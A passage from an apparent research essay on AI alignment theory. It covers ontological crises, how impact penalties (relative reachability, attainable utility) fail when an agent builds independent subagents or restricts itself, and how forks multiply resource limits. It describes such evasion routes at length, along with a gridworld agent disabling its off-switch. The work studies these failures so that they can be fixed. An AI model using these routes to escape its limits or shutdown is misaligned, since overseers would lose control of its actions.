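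### Whether an "I" tied to outputs solves the problem

De Blanc considers defining the agent's whole goal in terms of its inputs, as AIXI does with its reward signal. The set of possible inputs stays the same when the ontology changes, so the crisis never arises. He finds this unsatisfactory because people want the agent to change the world, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* objects more strongly, arguing that a utility function defined on a sensory channel is either wrong or contains a hidden second learning system that has to work out what the signal shows about the world. The commenter would define the function on the world model and let the agent locate itself in that model.

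The same objection applies to part of a self-indexed rule. In "I do not send customer data outside the company", the word "I" can be tied to an output channel and keep its referent through any change of ontology, but "customer data", "send" and "outside the company" can't. The makers could replace those terms with a ban on certain output strings, which would also survive the change, but the agent could then send the data in a code that the ban doesn't list. A rule that forbids the act itself has to refer to the world, and the words that do so need translating when the ontology changes.

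Some rules refer to the agent twice. In "I do not copy myself to another machine", "I" refers to whatever produces the outputs, and "myself" refers to an object that could be copied. The agent can apply "I" without a description of itself, but it needs one for "myself" to know whether copying its memory, its trained network or its instructions would count. If the agent changed its mind about which of these it is, it could copy the other two and believe that it had kept the rule.

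This also settles part of the earlier disagreement between Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov. Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) claims that a person can be selfish simply by treating the object labelled "SELF" in a mental model differently from other objects, whereas an AI that models the world as particles would have to inherit or learn a detailed description of itself. Nesov replied to a later version of Dai's question that a pointer is enough. He is right about rules that say "I do not", but if a rule mentions "myself", an agent with a model made only of particles would need Dai's description to know which particles the rule protects or restricts.

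Even a rule about an agent's outputs covers only the outputs it was written for. De Blanc leaves open what should happen when someone replaces an agent's sensors or motors, and engineers do the equivalent whenever they give a program a new tool. If the corridor agent's rule were "never press R" and somebody added a button U that also moved the agent right, the rule would not cover U. Demski and Garrabrant add that a real agent has no sharply defined input and output channels, and that a large enough world may contain copies of the agent with the same channels.

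The channel determines who is bound, as long as the channel itself stays the same. It doesn't preserve what the rule forbids, and a designer who relied on it for both would hide the crisis without preventing it.

### How people get through a crisis

Dai's essay opens with a robot that collects loose change around a house. Its model of the world consists of everyday objects, and its goal is a function of those objects. A prankster upgrades the model to particle physics. The goal function then receives a list of particles instead of coins and reports an error, and the robot crashes.

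People who have learned the same physics still pick up coins. Dai thinks this is because they never fully switch to the new model. They keep their values attached to an older model made of self, other people and inanimate matter, and use physics only for particular predictions. He calls this rather clever, since nobody then has to decide which patterns of particles make up a person. He doubts it would still work in a world with huge numbers of copied people, or with minds that had merged until no clear boundaries remained.

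An agent could do likewise, using its new model to make predictions and its old one to apply its rules. One commenter on Dai's essay describes how this might work. One process turns the world into the agent's old picture of it, and a second turns that picture into a judgement. Together, they already judge the real world, even if the old picture was crude. For the category-based rule, this would mean keeping the test the agent originally used to recognise AI systems. The rule would then still work if the new model merged "AI system" and "ordinary program" into one category, because the test would still separate them. The rule would be unreliable for kinds of things the test had never been applied to, such as uploads.

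LessWrong's reference entry on ontological crises gives a believer's loss of faith as the human example. Dai disagrees with this example because a world of self, other people and matter is much the same with or without gods. By his standard, learning "I am not an AI system" is also a mild change. Learning that the world has no separate systems would be a severe one, and he knows of no clear case of people coping with anything so drastic. He also takes seriously the possibility that no principled translation exists. Another commenter thinks instead that too many translations would work, since the only firm requirement is that the robot should still collect loose change in the house it was built for.

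### How badly a failed translation can end

Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has sorted the possible failures by how dangerous they are. In his example, an agent that wants to maximise pleasure over time discovers relativity and learns that time passes at different rates for people moving at different speeds. Depending on how it translates "time", it might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light or forbid them to move.

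| Result of the crisis | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't understand the world | Very unlikely, since its own discoveries caused the change | None |
| Its goal is scrambled and it can't affect the result | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
| Its goal is scrambled but it can affect the result | People may notice | Very high |
| Its goal is the old one plus a lot of noise | Hard to notice | Maximal |
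| Its goal is the old one plus a little noise | Some precautions may still work | High |

A small error can be more dangerous than a large one, because an agent whose goal still resembles the old one gives people much less warning. An agent with a bizarre new goal would still gain from acquiring power and pretending to be helpful, but its behaviour might look odd enough for people to catch it. Readers disputed the table's reassuring rows, arguing that an agent whose main goal has collapsed may contain parts, such as one that manages its memory, that still pursue their own aims competently.

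Armstrong was writing about goals, but a rule can fail even when the goal is unchanged, and that would be harder to notice than a changed goal. Suppose an agent's new model merges "AI system" into "software", and the agent still wants to finish its work. It behaves as before on jobs that need fewer than 100 units, and exceeds the limit on the first job that needs more. Its makers could test for this by giving it a job that needs more than 100 units after each major change to its model.

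### Extending concepts on purpose

Armstrong has since worked on preventing these failures. In *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer he co-wrote, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) observe that most concepts are bundles of features that usually occur together. Before the twentieth century, doctors could define death as the heart stopping, because everything else about death followed. A police AI with that definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. They call this breakdown "model splintering" and propose that the AI extend the old concept while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

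"AI system" is a bundle of this kind. It covers things that run on computer chips, that people made, and that nobody counts as a person, but something could have some of these features without the others. A *description* of "this system" is also a bundle, made up of a memory, a network, an account and a set of outputs. These don't always belong to a single machine, since three machines can share one output.

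In a 2022 podcast interview (AXRP episode 18), Armstrong says that some concepts have a single successor and others have several. Temperature, for example, has one in physics and another in the science of how warm things feel. He thinks human rights have been fairly easy to extend because so few things are nearly human, and that they would be harder to apply if large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive. A rule about AI systems will be harder to apply for the same reason if hybrids and uploads become common.

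Wentworth and Lorell offer a test for whether a concept is safe to carry over. Their *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden quantities. The first agent can guarantee that its quantity is recoverable from the second agent's, whatever that is, only if two conditions hold:

- **Mediation:** once the quantity is known, the separate observations give no further information about each other.
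- **Redundancy:** each observation is enough by itself to work the quantity out.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium passes both tests, because any large chunk of the gas reveals it and, once it is known, the atoms in one chunk give no further information about those in another. "AI system" does badly on redundancy, because a program's source code might settle whether it is an AI system while an hour of conversation with it might not. A translation may still exist, but nobody can count on one in advance. The theorem also requires the two models to make the same predictions about observations, and after a real discovery they often don't. For example, three steps right from the left end reach the other end in the four-square corridor model but not in the five-square one.

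A related paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), defines a linear translation between the features that two models use. These papers all deal with concepts that describe the world from outside. Their examples include death, temperature and happiness, but not the agent's concept of itself. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem would not settle that concept anyway, since two agents could agree on every quantity in their models and still not know which things in the model they were, like Lewis's two gods.

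One of Armstrong's suggestions does apply to an agent's concept of itself. When an old concept could correspond to several new ones, he says, an agent can act conservatively across all of them, although he calls this a placeholder rather than a complete method. For a prohibition, that means obeying every reading at once. The agent on three machines doesn't know whether its limit applies to each counter or to the total, so it stops when each counter reaches 33, for a total of 99 units.

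A rule that requires an action is harder to interpret. Suppose the email planner has the rule "this system shuts down when told". On the narrow reading, it switches off only itself, and the second program may keep sending emails. On the wide reading, it also switches off the second program, which other planners may be using. Neither reading is always the more cautious, so the planner's makers would have to choose one before the planner learned that it was only part of a larger system.

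## Whether a subagent falls under a limit placed on its maker

A limit on an agent may or may not restrain the subagents it makes, depending largely on whether the limit sets a minimum or a maximum for what the agent can do. If an agent must always be able to restore a backup, the agent and its subagent together can restore it. But a subagent may still be able to delete the backup even if the agent must never be able to. Stuart Armstrong worked this out for impact penalties in a 2020 series of posts, later combined as *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. Impact penalties are a good test of rules about "this system" because their formulas specify exactly whose power counts.

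### How an impact penalty works

An impact penalty is subtracted from an agent's reward when the agent moves the world, or its own power, away from a baseline. It is meant to discourage damage that nobody thought to forbid. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a room quickly when a vase is on the shortest path. A modest penalty for breaking things makes it worthwhile for the robot to go around the vase. The same penalty would still let a robot break eggs for an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty and there is no other way to earn it.

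In the form that Armstrong uses, the penalty is:

D = Σₖ wₖ · f(Vₖ(*s*) − Vₖ(*s′*))

- *s* is the current state of the world, and *s′* is the baseline state. The baseline might be the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- Each *k* is a possible goal, such as "a robot presses the red button". Vₖ measures how achievable that goal is from a given state, and wₖ is its weight.
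- f turns a difference into a penalty. The function max(0, *x*) penalises only increases, max(0, −*x*) penalises only decreases, and |*x*| penalises both.

Krakovna and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which changes only the signs.

Armstrong calls a penalty *indexical* if its values depend on which agent it is about. In the cases he studies:

Vₖ(*s*) = max over π of vₖ(*s*, π)

Here π is a policy, a plan for what the agent does in every situation, and vₖ(*s*, π) is how well goal *k* turns out if the agent follows that plan from state *s*. The maximum covers only this agent's policies, so Vₖ measures how well this agent could achieve the goal if it tried, whether or not it ever will. Although the formula doesn't contain the word "I", it refers to whatever one particular set of controls can do, as does the tag "R" on Robbie the Robot's map.

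### The agent and the red button

Armstrong's agent moves one square per turn on a grid. It earns a point the first time a robot steps on a blue button in the east, and the point is worth less the later this happens. The penalty uses only one *k*, the goal of having a robot step on a red button, which is also worth one point the first time. Pressing the red button has no other effect. The button represents a source of power that the agent's makers want it to keep away from.

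Without a subagent, the quickest way to press the red button is to walk there, so from *d* steps away its value is γᵈ, where γ is the discount factor. Armstrong leaves γ open. If it is 0.9, the button is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.430, from the agent's starting point eight steps away. Nothing in this world changes unless the agent acts, so 0.430 is also the baseline value on every later turn. A penalty on gains in power is then:

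D = max(0, 0.9ᵈ − 0.430)

The agent's penalty one step from the red button is 0.900 − 0.430 = 0.470. The short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one, so if the penalty has a large enough weight, the agent stays at least eight steps away and takes a winding corridor instead. That route takes 28 turns, which reduces the value of the blue button to about 0.052.

The agent could also make a subagent and stay where it is. The subagent takes the short corridor and reaches the blue button in nine turns, for a value of about 0.387 before allowing for the time spent building it. When the subagent is one step from the red button, the agent is still eight steps away, so the penalty is zero. The agent does better this way as long as building the subagent takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty.

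| Who is one step from the red button | Value of the red button to the agent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the agent is at its starting point | 0.430 | 0 |
| The agent | 0.900 | 0.470 |
| An independent subagent that will walk past | 0.430 | 0 |
| A subagent that obeys the agent's orders | 0.900 | 0.470 |
| An independent subagent that is about to press the button | 0.900 | 0.470 |

An obedient subagent doesn't help, because the agent could have the button pressed on the next turn by giving the order. That ability counts as the agent's own power even if it never gives the order. A subagent that is going to press the button doesn't help either, since the agent could achieve the goal by waiting.

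The independent subagent can therefore go right up to the button but can't press it early. The limit used to apply to what the agent could bring about, and now it applies to what actually happens. Armstrong describes this as a change from "do not have power to do" to "do not do".

The penalty thus in effect attributes a subagent's actions to the agent only if the agent controls the subagent. This gives the agent a reason to give up control of the subagents it makes. The agent's makers would usually want it to keep control, since it can stop an obedient subagent but may not be able to stop an independent one.

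### Why a minimum covers the pair and a maximum does not

The result does not depend on the details of the gridworld. Armstrong compares the agent's excess power, meaning how far its best possible result for goal *k* exceeds the baseline, with the excess power of the agent and subagent acting together. Let σ(π) be what the subagent does when the agent follows policy π:

P(agent) = max over π of vₖ(*s*, π, σ(π)) − Vₖ(*s′*)

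P(pair) = max over π and π′ of vₖ(*s*, π, π′) − Vₖ(*s′*)

In the formula for the pair, π′ can be any policy the subagent might follow. The argument has three steps:

1. The maximum for the pair covers every combination that the agent's maximum covers, plus those in which the subagent behaves differently. So P(pair) ≥ P(agent).
2. If f penalises lost power, it never rises as power rises. The pair's penalty is therefore no larger than the agent's, and a limit on the agent's penalty also limits the pair's.
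3. If f penalises gained power, it never falls as power rises. The pair's penalty is then at least as large as the agent's, and the agent's can be zero while the pair's is high.

In the first gridworld, P(agent) is 0 and P(pair) is 0.470, because the two together could choose to send the subagent onto the red button.

In a second gridworld, the agent can lose power by making a subagent. The agent starts 15 steps from the red button, so its baseline value is 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.206, and it is penalised if its value falls below that. It can make a mobile subagent only by giving away its own legs. If the subagent is independent and never goes to the button, the agent can no longer get the button pressed and incurs a penalty of 0.206 every turn. If the subagent presses the button, the agent's value still falls, because the button works only once and has no value afterwards. An obedient subagent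 avoids the penalty, but only because the agent can still send it to the button and so keeps the power the penalty is meant to preserve.

A penalty on gained power still has some effect. The result the two robots actually bring about can't be better for goal *k* than the best the agent could have achieved. So if the agent's penalty is zero, the red button's expected value under the robots' actual plans is at most 0.430. They may gain the ability to press the button sooner, as long as they don't use it.

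With |*x*| as the function, the pair has to avoid both losing power and using too much of it. Armstrong thinks this is very feasible. He compares it to carrying little cash but also a bank card, so that he could always withdraw more.

The same reasoning explains why the rule "I use no more than 100 units" left the subagent without a limit in the earlier example. The rule sets a maximum, and a pair always uses at least as much as either of its members.

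### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The two best-known indexical penalties differ in which changes from the baseline they penalise. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, treats every possible state of the world as a goal and measures how easily the agent could reach it. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states compared with the baseline, with any gain counted as zero.

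For example, a room might contain two vases, each either whole or broken, giving four possible states. If we ignore the agent's position and any delay, breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both leaves only one state reachable, so the penalty is 0.75. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. It gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

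Alex Turner and colleagues developed attainable utility, which uses a set of reward functions as its goals and penalises any increase or decrease in the agent's ability to achieve them. The penalty is meant to prevent the agent from becoming more powerful, which has probably happened if it can suddenly achieve many different goals.

A subagent therefore leaves relative reachability intact if the baseline is the world where the agent did nothing, but it defeats most of the purpose of attainable utility. Strictly, this difference comes from the choice of f, and designers could combine either set of goals with any of the three functions. Turner agreed that the two measures have the same formal problem, and that attainable utility fares worse in practice because it is meant to keep power low.

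The *Appendix* to Armstrong's series gives an example of how much power the measure can miss. Alcoves line a long corridor, and any robot that enters one permanently gains the ability to teleport. A penalty on changes in its power keeps the agent exactly two moves from the nearest alcove, so it zigzags along the corridor towards its goal. A subagent can enter an alcove and gain the ability to teleport anywhere without changing the agent's own measured power.

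### When the baseline depends on the agent's last action

Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), explains in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the baseline is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause. Her earlier paper with Orseau and colleagues compares three candidate baselines using two conveyor belt examples.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. On the first belt, a dish of sushi is moving towards a hungry customer. Eating it would be an irreversible change from the starting state, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt to prevent that.

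The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything. It solves that problem because the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But on the second belt, a vase is about to fall off, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. Because the vase breaks in the baseline world, the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward and lets it break.

The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both faults. It compares the present state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on just its last turn. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it. In tests on small gridworlds, relative reachability and attainable utility both performed well with this baseline, but none of the environments involved a subagent.

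Armstrong shows in *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* that a subagent completely defeats a penalty that uses the stepwise inaction baseline. Once the subagent exists, the agent can do nothing on every turn, which is what the baseline assumes it did. The states *s* and *s′* are then identical, so D is zero, whatever the subagent does and whatever the penalty measures. The table summarises his results for a world without chance events.

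| Type of penalty | Example | Does it still restrain the pair under the inaction baseline? | And under the stepwise baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical | Twenty billion questions | Yes | No |
| Indexical, on lost power | Relative reachability | Yes | No |
| Indexical, on gained power | The half of attainable utility that limits power | Mostly not | No |

The right-hand column is the same throughout because the baseline is itself indexical. "If *this agent* had done nothing last turn" refers to one agent's actions, so comparing against it shows no change once another agent does the work.

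### A penalty on changes to the world

The non-indexical penalty in the table comes from Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. It compares the world in which people switch the AI on with the world in which they don't, using a very long list of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The nickname "twenty billion questions" refers to the length of the list. One version of the penalty is:

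R = max over *v* of |P(*v* | on) − P(*v* | off)|

Here *v* is a combination of values for all the variables, and P is its probability. If the only variable were whether Shanghai closes up or down, and switching the AI on raised the chance of "up" from 50% to 53%, R would be 0.03.

The figure would be the same whether the AI moved the market itself, made a subagent that did, or made a subagent that made another that did. None of them would be running if people had left the AI off, so everything they do counts as a difference between the two worlds. The formula refers to the AI only to define those two worlds, so nobody has to identify the AI, or anything it made, within them. The formula therefore has the same effect as a rule attributing to the AI everything its creations do, through any number of generations, but nobody has to define "creation".

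A non-indexical penalty treats an agent and its subagent alike, but it doesn't measure power until somebody uses it. For example, a non-indexical version of the red-button penalty would depend on whether a robot presses the button, so neither the agent nor the subagent would incur a penalty for standing beside it. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the listed variables to whatever values it wanted. They want many varied questions because the penalty has to apply before the AI gets that far.

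The formula above also gets weaker as the list gets longer. With ten up-or-down variables there are 1,024 combinations, and without the AI each might have a probability of 1/1,024. If the AI forces one variable to "up", half the combinations double in probability and the other half become impossible. R is then only 1/1,024, compared with 0.5 if that variable were the only one on the list. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could also work. For instance, adding up the differences gives 1 in both cases.

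### What a penalty on the world costs

A rule about outcomes also covers changes that other people make. The inaction baseline excludes changes that would have happened anyway, such as the customer eating the sushi, but not people's reactions to the AI. If an AI suggests a treatment and doctors adopt it, every resulting change in the hospitals counts against the AI, which gives it a reason to discourage the doctors.

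Leaving out human reactions would give the agent an incentive to get things done by manipulating people, since nothing they did would count towards its impact, as a commenter on *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* points out. The commenter also doubts that counting reactions would lead an agent to freeze people in place, because that would be a very large effect, and suggests that the agent might just avoid undue influence. A formula that ignores what independent people do will also ignore what independent subagents do, unless it distinguishes between them.

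Chance is easier to deal with. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and she wins. The AI's presence changed the result, but many trivial events could have done the same, and nobody could have predicted which way it would go. The probability that Alice wins is nearly the same with the AI on or off, so a penalty that compares probabilities is small. A penalty that compared actual outcomes would count Alice's whole term as the AI's impact.

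The penalty also applies to the good effects people want from the AI. Curing cancer would change many variables, so Armstrong and Levinstein devote much of their paper to ways of permitting a chosen large effect while still restricting others.

Somebody also has to choose the variables. The AI's own electricity use can't be one of them, because it differs between the two worlds however well the AI behaves. Other choices depend on what people value. Krakovna told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. That makes it harder to write a short, general formula that suits every agent.

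### Adding the subagent to the formula

One way to repair the indexical penalty is to add the subagent's power to the agent's, but the formula would then need to identify the subagent in advance and specify what the subagent "could" do. In the first gridworld, the added term would restore the missing 0.470 when the subagent stood beside the red button.

Armstrong shows the difficulty by replacing the subagent with a boulder, which the agent sends rolling down the short corridor to the blue button. The boulder also passes one step away from the red button, but it makes no sense to ask what would happen if it decided to turn south. Its momentum prevents it from turning. A subagent programmed to follow a fixed route can't turn either. Armstrong asks how they differ, given that the laws of physics determine the position of both.

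Determining whether something has power of its own is harder than determining which processes an agent started. We could tell from a log that the agent set both the boulder and the subagent in motion, but not which of them has power of its own, and the formula requires a number for that power.

A reader of the combined post compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age and many other facts, and people have developed a complex set of rules for deciding. The reader expected that robust impact measures would similarly have to encode particular facts about their surroundings. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility "a red herring in impact measurement". He thought a simple measure of the agent's own power would be enough, if somebody could find the right one.

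The reader had also tried removing the comparison with inaction from attainable utility. He thought the agent would then have an incentive to stop people from becoming too good at any of the listed goals. Turner replied that in a fully observable world the change would instead stop people from pursuing those goals at all.

### Krakovna's objections

Krakovna pointed out early on that the baseline causes part of the problem, and Armstrong then separated the two effects, as in the table above. In the discussion that followed, Krakovna argued that the stepwise baseline was never meant to be used in its bare form, because it also misses ordinary delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a high building, the vase is still whole one turn later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken whatever the agent did on its last turn.

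The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which compares the futures that would follow from the current state and from the baseline state if the agent did nothing from then on. The vase breaks only in the future that follows from the current state, so the agent is penalized for dropping it. Krakovna argued that rollouts would also capture a new subagent's later actions, provided that they affected one of the goals in the penalty. Designers could ensure this by including a goal such as "reach any state except the one before the subagent existed".

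Armstrong, in *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, answered that this would require a general definition of a subagent, a problem he suspects nobody can solve. He added that it isn't enough to show that the subagent incurs a penalty, because the penalty must also be larger than that for other useful actions. Making a subagent might incur a smaller penalty than almost anything else the agent could do, since its effects can be controlled very finely and the agent incurs no further penalty afterwards.

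Krakovna replied that her proposal needs no definition, because designers only have to identify the starting state. She is right, but moving a chair would meet the goal of reaching any other state just as creating a subagent would. Her proposal avoids the definition by penalising almost every change, so it doesn't answer Armstrong's point about relative cost.

Krakovna did accept that an agent could benefit from having a subagent, and gave the example of a car on a winding road. Rollouts compare each turn of the wheel with a future in which the car goes straight and crashes, so the agent is penalized at every bend for staying on the road. If a subagent drives while the agent does nothing, the agent avoids these penalties. She regards this as a general fault in rollouts that needs fixing.

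Armstrong concluded that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that begins when the agent makes the subagent. This is an improvement because the subagent's effects count again, but the difference between minimums and maximums also returns. In the world with the alcoves, the subagent could not press the red button but could still learn to teleport.

### Turner's response

In the comments on Vika's post, Turner said impact measures have two purposes, stopping AI systems from seeking catastrophic amounts of power and preventing side effects such as broken vases. He thinks preventing side effects is hopeless without limiting power-seeking, at least for a superhuman agent. The subagent problem is therefore worst for the purpose he thinks most important. In the discussion of the *Appendix*, he called solving this problem "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

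His own attempt, also from 2020, replaces the list of goals with a single one: the goal that the agent is already pursuing. An agent usually wants power because power helps it achieve its goal. With some other goal as the measure, it might find a way to gain power that didn't affect that goal. But it can't become better able to achieve its own goal while its ability to achieve that same goal stays level. In words, the revised penalty is:

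penalty = λ × max(gain in ability, 0) ÷ cost of doing nothing

- λ is the weight of the penalty.
- The gain in ability is how much better the agent could do at its goal from the next turn onwards if it takes the action than if it does nothing.
- The cost of doing nothing is how much the agent would lose, by the standard of its goal, if it wasted the current turn.

The division keeps the penalty from shrinking when the absolute differences are small, as they might be for an agent that is already very capable. Turner also stopped penalising decreases, because a cautious agent often has to pass up chances to do better.

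He tried the formula in one small gridworld, where an agent could disable its own off-switch. With the original attainable utility penalty, the agent disabled the switch at penalty weights up to 1, but with the revised penalty it did so only at weights up to 0.125. This result is encouraging, but the test didn't include a subagent.

Other researchers objected that the new measure no longer serves the second purpose. Breaking a vase seldom makes an agent better at its task, so the revised penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid the vase.

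The penalty is also still measured against doing nothing, so an agent that does nothing gains no ability, by definition, and receives no penalty. Armstrong pointed out privately to Turner that an agent with a subagent could do nothing forever. He also argued that the agent might be able to make the subagent without a penalty, a problem the forum user Ofer had raised first.

Turner published both points as open problems. He noted that people had often declared attainable utility doomed over faults that a redesign later fixed, and he expected the same here. But he accepted that this fault had survived all his other improvements, which was some evidence that it was harder to fix.

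Armstrong then described a version of the problem without a subagent. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own actions. In the first gridworld, an agent that had made itself unable to turn while walking could go straight past the red button without a penalty, because it could no longer step onto the button. A subagent just allows much finer control over which abilities the agent gives up. Turner largely agreed, and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive for an agent to restrict itself.

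Nayebi later built a version of the attainable utility penalty into the fourth of his five objectives, the one against irreversible effects. Any subagent that his agent creates inherits that penalty, so the agent's own penalty doesn't have to measure what the subagent can do.

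## Whether commitments bind copies and forks

Each copy of an agent starts with all the original's commitments, word for word, but "I" refers to a different machine in each copy. A commitment that suited one agent may permit too much when two agents hold it, or become impossible to keep. An agent that foresees this may want to change its commitments before it is copied.

### One unit for me or two for the other copy

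In the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai describes a selfish agent that knows somebody is about to copy it. One of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself (option A) and 2 units for the other copy (option B).

Before the copying, the selfish agent regards both copies as its future. If it has an even chance of becoming either, option A gives it an expected 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units and option B gives it 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit, so it wants the copy with the choice to choose B. After the copying, that copy knows which one it is. Option A gives it 1 unit and option B gives it nothing, so it chooses A. The agent therefore has a reason to turn itself into a different kind of agent before the copying, while it still prefers B.

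Dai lists three ways to design a selfish agent:

1. It values its own perceptions, as AIXI values its reward signal.
2. It has a fixed goal about the world, which has included a detailed description of the agent from the start.
3. It begins by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

An AI with the third design cares about both copies until one of them sees that it has the choice. That copy then stops caring about the other, which hasn't seen this, and chooses A, as an AI with the first design does.

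Dai says neither design is reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent of either kind would want to change how it decides if it examined itself. His test is the Counterfactual Mugger, who tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, he pays the agent a much larger sum, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. With stakes of $100 and $10,000, an agent that would pay on tails can expect to gain 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 before the toss. Once the agent has seen tails, paying just costs it $100, so both designs refuse.

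The second design is stable because nothing it observes changes its goal. How it treats copies depends on its description of itself. If the description fits both copies, each copy values both, and the one choosing takes B. If the description is "the copy in room 1", both copies will work for the one in room 1.

An agent of the third kind could become stable by freezing its current values, but the result depends on when it does this. If it freezes them just before the copying, each copy will always care about both copies. If each copy freezes its values a minute after learning which copy it is, it will always care only about itself. Dai points out that a person might instead regard the earlier changes in their values as mistakes and reverse them. Someone who reversed them all, back to before the first observation, would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't conclude which approach is right.

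### The 100-unit agent after a fork

A fork changes the rule "I use no more than 100 units" in the same way it changes the selfish agent's "me". *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend up to 100 units and produces two successors. If each successor receives the original's permissions, the pair can spend 200 units without either exceeding its limit.

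If the agent had already spent 40 units, copying its memory would also copy its counter, so each copy would start at 40 and stop after spending another 60. The total would be 40 + 60 + 60 = 160. In general, an agent that becomes *n* agents after spending *s* units can reach a combined total of *s* + *n*(100 − *s*), including what it spent before the fork. If the counters restart at zero, as they do for a new Linux process, the total for two copies is 240.

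The copied counter also makes a copy on a new machine wrongly count the original's 40 units as its own. Philosophers call a human memory of this sort a quasi-memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) explains that a quasi-memory has the right causal link to an event that happened to somebody, but not necessarily to the person who remembers it. The makers of a limited agent may welcome the miscount because it makes the copy stop sooner.

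The other three wordings do no better if an engineer makes the copies:

- **Category-based:** The rule covers both copies, and nobody needs to know which is the original, but the total is still 200.
- **Inheritance:** Neither copy made the other, so neither had a duty to pass the rule on. Both have it anyway because the engineer copied the text, and they too can use 200 units.
- **Attribution:** The copies are more like siblings than parent and child, so neither counts the other's use as its own and the total is again 200.

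If the agent copies itself, the original and the copy may both remember doing so. Under an attribution rule, each might then count the other as its creation and stop when their combined use reaches 100 units. But if a log shows which is the original, only the original has to count the other's use. The original might use 60 units and then find that the copy has used 100, which puts the original in breach even though it did nothing further.

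The makers could extend the attribution rule to "whatever is used by any agent descended from the first holder of this rule". That would cover siblings, and records could show which agents were descendants. But each copy would have to know about the others. If somebody restored a second copy from a backup without the first copy knowing, the first would keep using all 100 units.

Zhu and Wang avoid this problem by keeping the accounts in a ledger outside the agents. When an agent forks, the ledger retires the original and divides its unspent allowance among the copies. An agent with 60 units left could become two agents with 30 each, and neither would need information about the other.

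Some legal proposals also place the duty outside the copies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) groups an agent and all agents whose authority derives from it, including copies, into a "collection" for which one person is responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. They propose a type of company that people own and AIs run. The company would hold the computing power, and any AI acting for it would need its digital certificate. If the company had 100 units of computing power, the assistant and its copies would have to share them, whether a court counted one agent or eighteen. Neither proposal addresses what a copy's own rule requires when there is no ledger or company.

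### A commitment that belongs to the decision procedure

Copies can work out an answer for themselves using functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). A causal decision theorist asks which physical act would cause the best outcome, while a functional decision theorist asks which output of their decision procedure would. If the procedure runs on two machines, its output determines what both do.

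Suppose two fresh copies share a cluster, and each can take either 50 or 100 units. Each unit is worth 1 point to the copy that uses it, but every unit over 100 in total slows the cluster and costs each copy 0.8 points. The table gives one copy's score:

| | The other copy takes 50 | The other copy takes 100 |
|---|---|---|
| This copy takes 50 | 50 | 10 |
| This copy takes 100 | 60 | 20 |

A causal decision theorist reasons that its choice can't affect the other copy's. Taking 100 earns 10 more points whatever the other copy does, so both copies take 100 and score 20. A functional decision theorist reasons that two copies running the same procedure on the same inputs will make the same choice. They will score 50 if both take 50 and 20 if both take 100, so both take 50.

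The copies don't need a contract or anyone to enforce one. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), a functional decision theory agent facing an accurate predictor treats its decision process as if it were as visible as a public commitment. It does what it would have wanted to commit to, whereas a causal decision theorist would pay to have its tempting options removed.

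Dai's case needs a further step, because only one copy chooses and it knows which one it is. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) identifies two changes an agent must make to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act. It must choose a general rule for deciding instead of a single decision, and ignore its observations when it evaluates that rule. The second change makes no difference in the cluster example, where both copies face the same choice with the same information. It is decisive in Dai's case, because the copy then compares "choose A if asked" with "choose B if asked" from the position before the copying, and prefers B.

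The central idea of Dai's updateless decision theory is to ignore one's observations in this way. *Another attempt to explain UDT* sums it up as "You're all your copies at once."

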